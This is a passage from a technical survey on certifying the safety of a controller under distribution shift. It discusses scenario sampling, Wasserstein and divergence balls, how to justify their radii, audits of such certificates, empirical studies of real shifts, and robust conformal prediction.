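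They therefore study the joint problem directly, for sets with a known mean and an upper limit on dispersion. They find an efficiently solvable reformulation under three conditions:

- The design variables do not multiply the uncertain quantities.
- The possible cases form a cone, such as all vectors or all vectors with non-negative components.
- The dispersion measure doubles when all deviations double. Mean absolute deviation qualifies, but variance does not because it quadruples.

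Relaxing any of these conditions even slightly makes the general problem NP-hard, so no method is likely to solve all large instances efficiently. When the conditions hold, the approach scales well. Hanasusanto and colleagues solved problems with more than 320,000 safety conditions in project management and image reconstruction.

Using the mean absolute deviation D also changes the required margin. If a share q of the cases has a margin of zero or less and the mean margin is m, these cases contribute at least q·m to D, and the cases above the mean contribute just as much. The risk is therefore at most D/(2m). For the delays, D is 7.2 ms, so a 5% target requires a mean margin of 72 ms and a controller that passes at delays up to 86 ms. Using the variance instead allows 66 ms, but does not give the same efficient solution for joint requirements.

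### Sampling from the worst distribution in a class

Sampling can still certify a broad class if the user knows which member is the worst and draws the scenarios from it. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, found such a member for a class suggested by manufacturing tolerances. The user knows only a nominal value and a range for each parameter and assumes that

- the parameters vary independently,
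- positive and negative deviations of the same size are equally likely, and
- larger deviations are no more likely than smaller ones.

Any distribution of one parameter that meets these conditions is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals centred at the nominal value, possibly with some probability on that value. If the parameters are independent, their joint distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions on boxes. Its risk is a weighted average of the risks on those boxes, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Lagoa and Barmish (2002) call this the Truncation Principle in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*. It reduces a search over all distributions in the class to a search over box sizes.

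If the set of passing cases is convex and symmetric about the nominal values, the largest box gives the highest risk. The user can then draw 1,375 models uniformly from the full ranges. If all of them pass, the test certifies a risk of at most 1% for every distribution in the class, without requiring a stricter risk level. The same holds if the passing set is "unirectangular", which means that if a case passes, so does every case in the box between it and the nominal point.

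Without these conditions, uniform sampling can be too optimistic. Lagoa and Barmish describe a circuit with two uncertain capacitors whose output voltage must stay below a limit. The circuit failed about 31% of the time under uniform sampling from the full ranges, but about 51% of the time when the ranges were narrower, because cases close to the nominal values failed more often. They found the worst ranges with a grid search, which becomes impractical with many parameters.

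A modified test avoids the search. For each uniform draw, the user checks the entire box between the nominal point and the draw, and counts a pass only if every case in the box passes. The resulting risk estimate is conservative for every distribution in the class, whatever the shape of the passing set. Lagoa and Barmish applied this test to the stability of a system with 12 uncertain coefficients, using ranges about 40% wider than those for which classical theory guarantees stability. In 100,000 ordinary uniform draws, 99.951% of the systems were stable. The box test gave 99.936%, so covering the whole class lowered the estimate by only 0.015 percentage points. However, this example had a quick, exact way to check a whole box, which a general simulator lacks.

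If the passing set is convex but not symmetric, the user can instead require both a deviation and its mirror image to pass. This at most doubles the estimated risk. Another version drops the independence assumption and assumes that all directions of deviation are equally likely. If moving a passing case towards the nominal point never makes it fail, the uniform distribution on the full ball is then the worst case.

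The assumptions are doubtful for the running controller. P is not symmetric, since most delays are short and a few are long. Ageing sensors would shift all the delays upwards, and a cold factory could change friction and delay together. The class fits parts from a well-centred production line much better than a simulator with unknown errors.

### An analytic bound for independent perturbations

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, keep the independence assumption but need no scenarios. They consider requirements that are linear in the uncertain quantities. Suppose the controller has a nominal margin b and fails when z₁ξ₁ + … + z_dξ_d exceeds it, where ξⱼ is a perturbation and zⱼ its effect. For any t > 0, the risk is at most

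e^(−tb) · E[e^(tz₁ξ₁)] · … · E[e^(tz_dξ_d)].

Independence makes the expectation of the product equal to the product of the expectations. The user can therefore find the worst distribution of each perturbation separately and then choose the t that gives the lowest bound. If each perturbation lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero, its factor is at most e^(t²zⱼ²/2), and the risk is at most ε when

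b ≥ √(2 ln(1/ε)) · √(z₁² + … + z_d²).

The next table compares the nominal margins that different assumptions require for 100 perturbations with zⱼ = 1, each between −1 and 1. The last row is for symmetric unimodal perturbations. Nemirovski and Shapiro give these the same factor as a uniform distribution on the full range, and the row uses the upper bound e^(t²/6) on that factor.

| Further assumptions | 5% target | 10⁻⁶ target |
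|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Zero means, no correlation (Cantelli) | 43.6 | 100 |
| Zero means, independence | 24.5 | 52.6 |
| Independence, each symmetric and unimodal | 14.1 | 30.3 |

The advantage over Cantelli's inequality is greatest for rare failures, because the margin grows only with the square root of ln(1/ε).

Nemirovski and Shapiro also compared their method with the scenario approach on a portfolio of 65 assets with known distributions and a 5% risk target. Their bound gave a guaranteed profit of 5.86%, compared with 5.57% from 14,684 scenarios. That sample size comes from an early formula, whereas the formula from the first section requires only 2,038 scenarios for the same 66 decision variables and β = 0.001. Using fewer scenarios would probably have raised the profit and might have reversed the ranking. For a 0.1% target at β = 10⁻⁴, the early formula requires about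 1.26 million scenarios and the newer one about 109,000, while the computation for the analytic bound does not grow.

The smaller margin depends on the perturbations being independent. If a common cause sets all 100 perturbations to +1 or all to −1 with equal probability, each still has mean zero and stays within its range, but a controller with a nominal margin of 24.5 fails half the time.

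## Setting and defending the radius

A certificate for a ball protects the user only if the deployment distribution Q lies inside the ball. The user can't establish this from the passing scenarios or from β, so they have to defend the radius separately, with measurements, records or physics.

### A curve instead of a single number

Reporting the certified risk as a function of r, with the break-even radius marked, is more informative than reporting it for a single r that every reader must accept. The next table does this for the controller with 1,375 passes and a 5% target. The last column applies if the controller also passed all 1,375 inflated tests at R = 10 ms.

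| Radius as a share of break-even | Total variation (break-even 0.04) | Kullback-Leibler (0.041) | Type-1 Wasserstein (0.4 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 25% | 2% | 2.7% | 2% |
| 50% | 3% | 3.6% | 3% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 200% | 9% | 7.2% | 9% |

Computing the curve takes no extra scenarios, and it shows how the certified risk changes if r is wrong. If the delays in deployment differ from the simulated ones by 0.8 ms on average instead of 0.4 ms, the certified risk is 9% instead of 5%. The user still has to find out whether 0.4 ms is a believable limit. Setting r to the break-even radius doesn't settle this, because that radius measures only how much shift the certificate tolerates and gives no evidence about how much shift to expect.

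### Sampling error and the number of parameters

The shrinking radius for a Wasserstein ball around the data comes from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin (2015). In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues (2024) restate it for light-tailed distributions, those for which the average of exp(‖ξ‖^a) is finite for some a larger than the type p of the distance. In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) list two alternatives to the light-tail condition, a bounded support or bounds on the moments.

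With m uncertain parameters, the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/max(m, 2p)). For type 1 and m above 2, this is the N^(−1/m) rate from the earlier comparison of centres, and with ten parameters halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. (For type 2, Rychener and colleagues print the faster rate N^(−2/m) when m is above 4. This cannot be right, because the type-2 distance is never smaller than the type-1 distance. The rate fits the squared distance.)

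A better proof would not remove the problem. Suppose each of ten parameters is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two cases is the sum of the differences in all ten, so the maximum distance is 10. Suppose also that the true distribution is uniform. However 1,375 data points are arranged, a new case lies on average at least 1.0 from the nearest one, because the regions close to so few points fill only a tiny part of a ten-dimensional cube. Any coupling pairs each case with some data point, so the type-1 distance between the true distribution and the empirical distribution is at least 1.0. With 1.4 million data points, it is still at least 0.5.

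If the controller passes everywhere within R of every data point, the exact test for a ball around the data covers a radius of 0.05R at a 5% target. A radius of 1.0 would therefore require R = 20, twice the largest possible distance. To use R = 1 instead, which allows every parameter to move by a tenth of its range, the user would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁶ measured factories.

If no change is expected after data collection, a finished controller needs only 270 measured factories to meet the same target, because the plain scenario bound does not depend on m. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compare the ball to a goodness-of-fit test, with the radius as the threshold for rejecting a candidate distribution. In ten dimensions such a test rejects very few candidates, and the ball must contain all the others.

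### Why samples cannot bound the stronger distances

The Wasserstein radius at least shrinks. For total variation and Kullback-Leibler, samples alone give no useful upper limit.

Suppose P is a continuous distribution of environment models, and Q gives equal probability to each of 10¹² models drawn independently from P. Q puts all its weight on a finite set that has probability zero under P, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in both directions. If we draw 10⁵ cases from Q, the chance that any two coincide is about 0.5%. If none coincide, the cases are 10⁵ independent draws from P, and no test can distinguish them from a sample taken directly from P.

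Suppose a method used samples to compute an upper limit on the total variation distance between their distribution and P, and the limit was wrong with probability at most β. On samples from Q, the method would have to return 1 almost every time. It would then have to return 1 almost as often on samples from P itself, where the true distance is zero. Giving Q more than 10¹² points can make the 0.5% arbitrarily small.

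The example applies to real simulators. A computer stores numbers with finitely many digits, so every simulator's output has a distribution on a finite set, and the total variation distance between that distribution and a continuous real-world one is exactly 1.

Samples can still show that a distance is large. If long sensor delays make up 10% of the simulated cases, and the data clearly show that they make up about 20% of the real ones, the total variation distance is at least about 0.1. Putting an upper limit on the distance requires an assumption about the distributions, such as that they belong to a known family with a few parameters, as in Lam and Li's method, or that the possible cases form a finite list.

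Even if every case falls into one of only 20 categories, the user needs about 14,800 real cases for standard inequalities to put the true category frequencies within 0.04 of the observed ones, in total variation and at β = 10⁻⁶. This bound doesn't cover differences within a category, where the models in which the controller fails could still be more common in deployment than in the sampled scenarios.

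### Comparing the simulator with reality

A user with both simulated and real cases could set the radius to the Wasserstein distance between the two samples plus an allowance for sampling error. Rychener and colleagues analyse a problem of this form, with some data from the target distribution and more from a source whose distance from the target is unknown. They show that the resulting ball around the source data contains the smaller ball around the target data, so the intersection of the two is just the smaller ball and the source data add no information.

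The measured distance is also misleadingly large. Suppose the user has measured 40 factories with ten parameters each, and the simulator draws from the correct distribution, again uniform. The measured distance between the 40 factories and the simulator's distribution will still be at least 1.4. At the break-even ratio of r = 0.04R, a perfect simulator would then need an inflation distance of 35 in a space where no two cases are more than 10 apart.

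Matched pairs avoid this. The user picks factories at random from the population where the controller will operate. For each factory, the simulator generates an environment model from the specification sheet, and an engineer then measures the real values. If the scenarios came from the same procedure, the pairs are draws from a coupling of P and Q. They directly bound the probability that a case moves farther than R, the term that the proof for Prohorov balls adds to p_R. This bound needs neither a radius nor Markov's inequality, and it does not depend on the number of parameters. If none of 339 pairs differ by more than R, that probability is at most 4% at β = 10⁻⁶. Together with 1,375 inflated passes, this meets the 5% target with a total error probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Forty pairs are too few, because even if none differ by more than R, the limit is 7.2% with only 95% confidence.

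For a single finished controller, measuring 270 factories for the direct test is less work than collecting 339 pairs. But the pairs do not involve the controller, so the same 339 can be reused for every later design tested at the same R, provided that the controller does not change the environment. The method also assumes that the parameters describe everything that matters. If the real factory contains a mechanism that the simulator has no parameter for, the measured differences will not include it.

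### Several sources and past environments

Designers often have no data from the place of deployment but plenty from similar places. Rychener and colleagues give the example of a retailer who enters a new country and already knows demand in others. If the retailer knows that the new distribution lies within r_k of the distribution in country k, the ball around the data from country k has radius r_k plus a bound on the sampling error. The new distribution lies in the intersection of these balls if all the sampling error bounds hold. If the bound for country k fails with probability at most β_k, the new distribution lies outside the intersection with probability at most the sum of the β_k. Each new source can make the intersection smaller, but computing the worst case over it is NP-hard unless the number of sources or the number of parameters is fixed.

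The method needs the limits r_k as inputs. Rychener and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version for a user who has only a prior belief about the distances. With no target data, the user enlarges each radius until the combined probability of a larger shift or a larger sampling error falls below β_k, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is.

Rychener and colleagues tested the approach on portfolios of three stock-market sector indices from Europe, the United States and the Pacific region, using data from one region to help choose a portfolio in another. They measured the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. With ten observations from Europe, adding United States data raised the ratio from 0.117 to 0.151. With 50 observations from the Pacific region, adding European data lowered it from 0.051 to 0.028. They conclude that extra data help when the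 markets are similar. Their results fit this only partly, because Pacific data also improved the European portfolios at every sample size. However, with only ten runs per setting, some of these gains are within the noise.

The experiments also don't show how to justify a radius. Rychener and colleagues chose the radii by trying many values and keeping the ones that did best on five further observations from the target market. A safety team cannot do this before deployment, and five observations give little information about a 5% risk.

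Past environments can also support a radius. Suppose a company has installed controllers at K sites and measured how far each site's distribution was from the simulator's. If the next site is like a random draw from the same population of sites, its distance is equally likely to hold any rank among the K + 1 distances, so it exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(K+1). With 19 past sites, the largest observed distance is a radius with 95% confidence.

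The number of sites used to set the radius limits the confidence of the whole certificate. The 1,375 scenarios have a β of 10⁻⁶, but if the radius comes from 19 sites, the overall chance of error is about 5%. More measurements at the same sites do not reduce it. Matching a β of 10⁻⁶ would take a million sites. Each measured distance also has sampling error, which is large when there are many parameters.

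### Limits from specifications and physics

A guaranteed tolerance sets the radius without statistics. If the manufacturer guarantees that every sensor delay lies within 2 ms of the value in the simulator, each real case can be paired with a simulated case at most 2 ms away, which gives a type-∞ radius of 2 ms. The tests at R = 10 ms cover this radius without an extra term, so the certified risk stays at 1%.

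When the tolerance applies to one step of a process, the user has to work out how the error builds up. Suppose the simulator's prediction for a single step is off by at most δ, and the real system multiplies an existing difference by at most a in each step. Starting both from the same state with the same disturbances, the difference after T steps is at most

δ(1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)).

With a = 0.9 this never exceeds 10δ, but with a = 1.1 it reaches about 1,164δ after 50 steps. An accurate one-step model can therefore justify a small radius for a system that damps errors, but not for one that amplifies them over many steps. Chaouach and colleagues cite several studies that take a similar approach, propagating transport-distance ambiguity sets through a system's dynamics.

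A genuine tolerance is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, but only for the cases it covers. A specification for working sensors doesn't cover jammed ones, so the user may need to allow for a share of arbitrary cases by moving from a type-∞ ball to a Prohorov ball.

### Ways around the dimension problem

Researchers have tried to avoid the N^(−1/m) rate in several ways, and each one pays for its gain with an assumption.

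If the user only wants to bound the average of one loss, the worst-case average over the ball only has to exceed the true average, and the ball does not have to contain the true distribution. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) cites Gao, among others, for guarantees of this kind. The average over N data points misses the true average by roughly 1/√N in any dimension. If the loss can rise by up to L per unit of distance, a ball of radius r adds about Lr to the data average, so a radius proportional to 1/√N can be enough. Halving that radius takes four times as much data, compared with 1,024 times as much for a ball that must contain the true distribution in ten dimensions.

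The gain applies only to sampling error in a single decision problem. Chaouach and colleagues point out that model predictive control and dynamic programming solve many problems under the same uncertainty, and in those cases the ball must contain the distribution. The gain also requires a finite L, which a pass/fail requirement does not have.

**Independent components.** Chaouach and colleagues assume that the uncertain quantity splits into independent parts, such as the disturbances acting on separate robots. They use the same N observations to build a ball for each part, and keep only the distributions with independent parts that each lie in the corresponding ball. The confidence that this set contains the true distribution is the product of the confidences for the individual balls. The set shrinks as N grows, at a rate that depends on the dimension of the largest part instead of on m.

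Standard one-dimensional inequalities give the size of the gain for ten independent parameters between 0 and 1. With 1,375 observations and a total β of 10⁻⁶, the radius is 0.09 for each parameter and 0.9 in total. An ordinary ball must have a radius of at least 1.0 for the uniform distribution, so the gain is small at this sample size. With 137,500 observations, the structured total falls to 0.09, while the ordinary radius is still at least 0.63. A radius of 0.05, which required 1.4 × 10¹⁶ factories with the ordinary ball, requires about 446,000 with the structured one.

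Chaouach and colleagues also define a second, convex set that admits some dependence between the parts and is easier to optimise over. Its guarantee still requires the parts to actually be independent. Friction and sensor delay, for example, are not independent if a cold factory changes both.

Papagoudis and Boskos divide the space of cases into fixed regions and set a separate limit on the movement that starts in each one. An ordinary ball limits only the total, so all the movement could start in the region that matters most to the decision, even if the data make such a lopsided error implausible.

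Their example places two fire stations in a rectangular city, each responsible for one district. They drew 100 incidents from a mixture of three uniform distributions and calibrated both kinds of set to 70% confidence. The ordinary ball had a radius of 0.319, while the local limits were 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109, which allow more movement in total but less in any one region. Over 100 repetitions, the local set gave the station location with the lower true expected cost 93% of the time for one district and 68% for the other.

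The radii came from a simulation that a user could copy for other sets:

1. List many candidate distributions from a class that is assumed to contain the true one.
2. Generate many datasets of the real sample size from each candidate.
3. Compute the distance from each dataset to its candidate, and find the radius that covers the required share of datasets.
4. Keep the largest of these radii over all candidates.

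Here the class contained only mixtures of the same three uniform distributions, with each weight within 0.1 of 1/3. Papagoudis and Boskos leave finite-sample guarantees to future work. The procedure also needs many datasets at high confidence, more than a million per candidate to resolve a β of 10⁻⁶. The example has only two dimensions and measures cost, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on a high-dimensional safety problem.

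The general theorem has to allow for the least favourable distribution, but real data often cluster in a small part of the space. *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti, 2026) takes advantage of this clustering with a bound that depends on the data. The method uses one part of the data to divide the space into regions, each with a representative point. It then counts how many of the remaining observations fall into each region and computes a confidence interval for the region's probability. An optimisation finds the largest Wasserstein distance consistent with all the intervals. The method assumes independent draws from one distribution and a known bounded set that contains every possible case.

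The table gives their bounds for the type-2 distance at β = 10⁻⁶. Every parameter has a range of length 1, and the last column shows the largest possible distance between two cases.

| Dataset | Parameters | Observations | Standard bound | New bound | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-turbine emissions | 11 | 31,733 | 2.96 | 0.76 | 3.3 |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 50 | 125,064 | 11.77 | 0.53 | 7.1 |
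| Medical images (OCTMNIST) | 784 | 92,477 | 58.87 | 6.92 | 28 |

In the last two rows, the standard bound exceeds the largest possible distance, so it is uninformative. For the particle data, the fair comparison is 0.53 against 7.1, which is still a large gain.

Even the new radii are large for a pass/fail certificate. Suppose the cases were environment models and a controller passed on every model within distance R of each representative point. At a 5% target and type 2, R would have to be about 4.5 times the radius. That makes R 2.4 for the particle data, a third of the largest possible distance, and 3.4 for the turbine data. The turbine value exceeds the largest possible distance, so the controller would have to pass on every possible model.

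### Radii that grow with time

If the distribution drifts, old samples lose value and the radius needed for the future keeps growing.

Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, extend the inflated test of Yan and colleagues to designs optimised on samples from a changing source. They assume either that a single number ρ limits the type-1 distance between the distributions at any two times, or that the limit is a known function of the two times. Either way, the user has to supply the limit.

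The bound printed in their main theorem for convex problems cannot be right, since it would grow with the number of samples even without drift. But the lemma behind it, which adds ρ/R to the probability of passing a test, leads to a usable version. For a convex design with d decision variables, N samples and a constant ρ, the probability that the current risk exceeds ε is at most

C(N, d) · (1 − ε + ρ/R)^(N−d).

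With five decision variables, a 5% target and ρ/R = 0.04, this takes about 5,200 samples to reach β = 10⁻⁶.

If the distance grows steadily with time, waiting for more data eventually stops helping. Suppose the delays can drift by 0.01 ms a day, the controller passes every test at R = 10 ms, and the target is 5%. A sample that is k days old then multiplies the error probability by 0.95 + 0.001k, and from 50 days on it contributes nothing. With one sample a day, the whole usable history only brings the error probability down to 0.29. Reaching 10⁻⁶ takes 12 samples a day over those 49 days. In general, the user needs roughly

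s · ε²R/(2v) ≥ ln(1/β),

where s is the number of samples per day and v is the drift per day. Halving the target risk therefore requires four times as many samples per day, whereas without drift it only doubles the total.

Drift also limits how long a certificate remains valid. The 1,375 inflated passes at R = 10 ms cover a type-1 radius of 0.4 ms. At 0.01 ms a day, drift can reach that limit in 40 days, even if the simulator was perfect at the start. If the simulator was already off by 0.3 ms, drift can reach the limit in 10 days.

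The rate of drift also needs evidence. If the daily changes are random and tend to cancel out, the typical distance grows with the square root of time, and a radius of 0.4 ms could remain large enough for years. If the sensors age in one direction, the distance grows in proportion to time. A few weeks of records may not be enough to distinguish these patterns. Neither accounts for a sudden change, such as a software update that adds 5 ms to every delay.

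## Checking the certificate against real distribution shifts

A certificate can be wrong even when its theorem is right, because the user may have drawn the scenarios, chosen the options or run the tests in a way that violates the theorem's assumptions. A reviewer can look for such errors before the controller is deployed. After that, only deployment data can show whether the certified limit holds.

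### Auditing the certificate

The reviewer starts with the nominal distribution P, since every later number depends on it. The record should identify the generator's version and settings and explain what happened to runs that did not finish. If the simulator crashed in 2% of the draws and the user replaced those draws with new ones, the scenarios come from P restricted to the models that the simulator can run, which lies at a total variation distance of 0.02 from P. That distance uses up half of the controller's break-even radius of 0.04 before any change in deployment.

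The reviewer then asks what the user fixed before seeing any results. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates for predictors that may decline to answer. It lists four things to fix before drawing the certification sample: the function that scores each prediction's reliability, the division of cases into groups, the order in which to try thresholds, and the distribution. For the controller, the counterparts are the finished design, the safety requirement, the inflation distances to try, and the generator.

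The radius r is an exception as far as β is concerned, because the bound from one set of test results holds at every r simultaneously. Picking r after seeing the results therefore doesn't make a false certificate more likely, but users may be tempted to tailor their justification for r to those results. If the tests gave a break-even radius of 0.4 ms and the first document to describe 0.4 ms as realistic is dated the next day, the reviewer should ask which measurements support that description.

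A false certificate also becomes more likely as a user tests more options. If β is 5% and a user tests 20 unsafe controllers, each on fresh scenarios, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 64%. Dividing β among the options keeps this chance at or below β, and requires relatively few extra passes when β is small. At β = 10⁻⁶, testing 20 options instead of one raises the number of passes needed for a 1% risk from 1,375 to 1,673 per option.

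Priye and colleagues calculate how many cases are needed to certify a predictor. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%, the true rate is 5%, and the user wants an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate. With a total error allowance β of 5%, a single group needs 179 cases, and 50 groups need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, closer to the target, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases. To avoid dividing β among several options, the user can set their order in advance, test each at the full β, and stop at the first failure. Priye and colleagues use this method for the thresholds within each group.

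If the certificate relies on inflated tests, the reviewer checks whether the user covered each whole neighbourhood or only a grid of points. A grid with a spacing of 1 ms covers the whole neighbourhood if the safety score changes by at most L per millisecond and exceeds L/2 at every grid point.

Finally, deployment cases that helped to set the radius or tune the controller cannot also serve as an independent check. Repeated cases from one site carry less information than the same number of independent cases. If the user logs 100 cases at each of 20 factories, and outcomes within a factory have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction reduces the 2,000 cases to about 183 independent ones. The log can also make the controller look safer than it is, for example if operators take over whenever conditions look difficult.

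If independent data show a failure rate clearly above 5%, bad luck with the scenarios is an unlikely explanation, since β is one in a million. More likely, the deployment distribution Q lies outside the ball or the audit missed something. A rate below 5% does not prove that Q lies inside the ball, because Q can be far outside it in a direction that does not affect this controller.

### How large real shifts are

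The electric-vehicle study tested its certificate on perturbations scaled to fit inside the ball, so those tests cannot show whether real shifts would fit. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined natural shifts in five datasets from the US census and traffic records in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They trained 22 kinds of algorithm, in more than 86,000 configurations, on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another.

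They distinguish two kinds of change. In an X-shift, some inputs become more or less common, as when the population ages. In a Y|X-shift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. To separate the two, they construct a shared distribution of inputs that are reasonably common in both places. Its density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the two input densities. They measure the Y|X part as the change in error on these shared inputs when the outcomes of one place replace those of the other.

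| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Share due to Y\|X-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

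Each drop is a change in the probability of one event, so it is a lower bound on the total variation distance. Sampling error aside, all six shifts lie outside a ball of radius 0.04, and a certificate for that ball would have understated the error each time. For Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of about 0.03 for the Puerto Rico shift, so that shift may or may not lie within the controller's break-even radius of 0.041.

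Liu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a variety of large shifts, so the table does not show how often a typical shift would stay inside the ball. Their wider comparison has the same limitation because it includes only pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. According to the main text, a Y|X-shift caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these 169 pairs (the introduction gives 80%).

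Y|X-shifts are common, which is a particular problem for certificates based on a simulator. The simulator determines from a model's parameters whether the controller passes, and the ball contains different distributions of those parameters. If the controller passes in the simulator but fails in a real factory with the same parameters, no ball around P accounts for the failure, whatever the radius. The user has to add a separate term w, the probability that the controller passes in the simulator and fails in the corresponding real environment. If w is 2%, the break-even radius for total variation falls from 0.04 to 0.02. Bounding w takes real trials, and a user who can run several hundred may as well test the controller directly.

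Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause many Y|X-shifts. They traced much of the Puerto Rico shift to graduates in occupations such as business and education, where language skills probably affect income. Adding a variable for English proficiency reduced the drop from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same variable made no significant difference when they applied a Californian model in South Dakota. In a simulator, the missing feature would be a parameter that the modeller left out, and the modeller may not be able to tell from one site's data which missing parameter matters at the next site.

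### Whether designing for the worst case helps

A ball can also guide training, by making the learner minimise its worst-case loss over the ball. Such methods did well in three of the seven settings that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, and poorly in the other four. The methods did better when the researchers used data from the target to choose hyperparameters, including the radius. The comparison slightly favours the other methods, because the robust ones all used neural networks while several competitors used tree ensembles, which tend to do better on tabular data.

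In the 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. They found that robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and the way of choosing its settings had a larger effect than the ambiguity set or its radius.

Namkoong's explanation, in the slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, is that the worst-case distribution a robust method trains against does not resemble the real targets. When his group trained tree models on the worst distribution from a Kullback-Leibler ball, the lowest accuracy across 50 states improved, but overall accuracy fell a lot. He argues that researchers choose ambiguity sets mainly for mathematical convenience and should model them on observed shifts instead. He still considers robust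 methods useful when the real shift can be described simply, for example as a change in the proportions of demographic groups.

These results do not contradict the theorems about certified risk. The benchmarks measure whether a robust method predicts more accurately, while a certificate guarantees only that the risk stays below a limit for distributions inside the ball. A very cautious design can meet that limit and still perform worse than an ordinary one almost everywhere.

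Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse this trade-off for losses with limited slope and a type-1 Wasserstein ball. They bound the excess loss under the actual target distribution by a sum of three terms:

The expression is the sum of L times the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball, a penalty that grows with r, and a remainder that does not depend on r.

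Enlarging the ball reduces the first term until the ball contains the target, and after that it only adds to the penalty. Choosing r well therefore requires some knowledge of the shift, which fits the improvement Liu and colleagues saw with target data. Li and colleagues find that the ball works best when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift.

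Other remedies can help more than a worst-case objective. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2022), a study of more than 85,000 models, found that pretraining and data augmentation gave large gains in many cases, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift.

### A certified predictor under shift

Priye and colleagues tested what happens to a certificate when the distribution changes. Their predictor answers a request only when its reliability score is high enough. Precision is the share of its answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of requests it answers. The certificate guarantees at least 90% precision on new requests from the certification distribution.

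One set of experiments used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the assistant's tasks. These make up 6.25% of the pool used for certification but 18.18% of the benchmark's official test data. If only this mix differs between the two, the total variation distance is 0.12, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.083 and the chi-square divergence is 0.24. These exceed the controller's break-even radii of 0.04, 0.041 and 0.16. But no request becomes more than 2.9 times as common, so the density-ratio set, which has a limit of 5, does contain the shift.

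In a controlled test, Priye and colleagues raised the out-of-scope share to 30%, and the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the certification data with the known proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. When they had to estimate the proportions, coverage was higher, at 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

They also turned a fraction of confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. This is a Y|X-shift, and reweighting by the inputs cannot correct it because the distribution of inputs is the same. With a 5% shift, new labels brought precision to 91.3%, but coverage fell to 51.7%, about half its earlier value. With a 10% shift, the procedure never issued a certificate. A 5% shift of this kind moves at most 0.05 of the probability, much less than the change in the out-of-scope share, yet it was harder to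 repair. The distance between two distributions is therefore a weak predictor of how much a user can recover after a shift.

### Robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses nearly the same reasoning as the scenario approach and clearly shows the effect of a ball of distributions. The user takes c calibration cases, scores each one by how wrong the prediction was, and uses the n-th smallest score as a threshold. A new case from the same distribution scores at or below the threshold with probability at least n/(c+1).

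Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, give a short proof based on the fact that the new case is equally likely to take any rank among the c+1 cases. For the same reason, a new scenario becomes a support constraint with probability at most d/(N+1). They use the result to stop an optimisation solver early, which cut solving time by more than 60%. For new problems from the same distribution, the answer is guaranteed to be within 0.1% of the best value with 95% probability.

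The guarantee is weaker than a scenario certificate in one respect, because its probability is an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,375 cases and a 95% target, the threshold is the 1,308th smallest score, and its true miss rate exceeds 5% in about 45% of calibration sets, though usually only slightly. Setting the threshold to the largest of the 1,375 scores instead is a scenario problem with one decision variable, and the miss rate is then at most 1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶.

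To cover a divergence or total variation ball, the user replaces the target miss rate with the perturbed risk level. That level is 1% at all the controller's break-even radii for these balls, so the threshold is always the 1,363rd smallest score. This higher threshold widens the predictions. Suppose the score is the error in a predicted sensor delay. Moving from the 95% to the 99% level widens the prediction interval by 31% if the errors are Gaussian, and by 54% if they follow a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails.

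*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) treats balls of distributions in which every case may move slightly and a few may move far. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the method to safe planning and explains that the user raises the threshold's quantile level by the share of cases that may move anywhere, then adds the most that a small movement can change a score. If 4% of the delays may change arbitrarily and the rest by up to 2 ms, the threshold is the 1,363rd smallest error plus 2 ms. This is the conformal version of the inflated test and, like that test, gives no finite interval once 5% of the cases can move anywhere.

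### How long a monitor takes to notice

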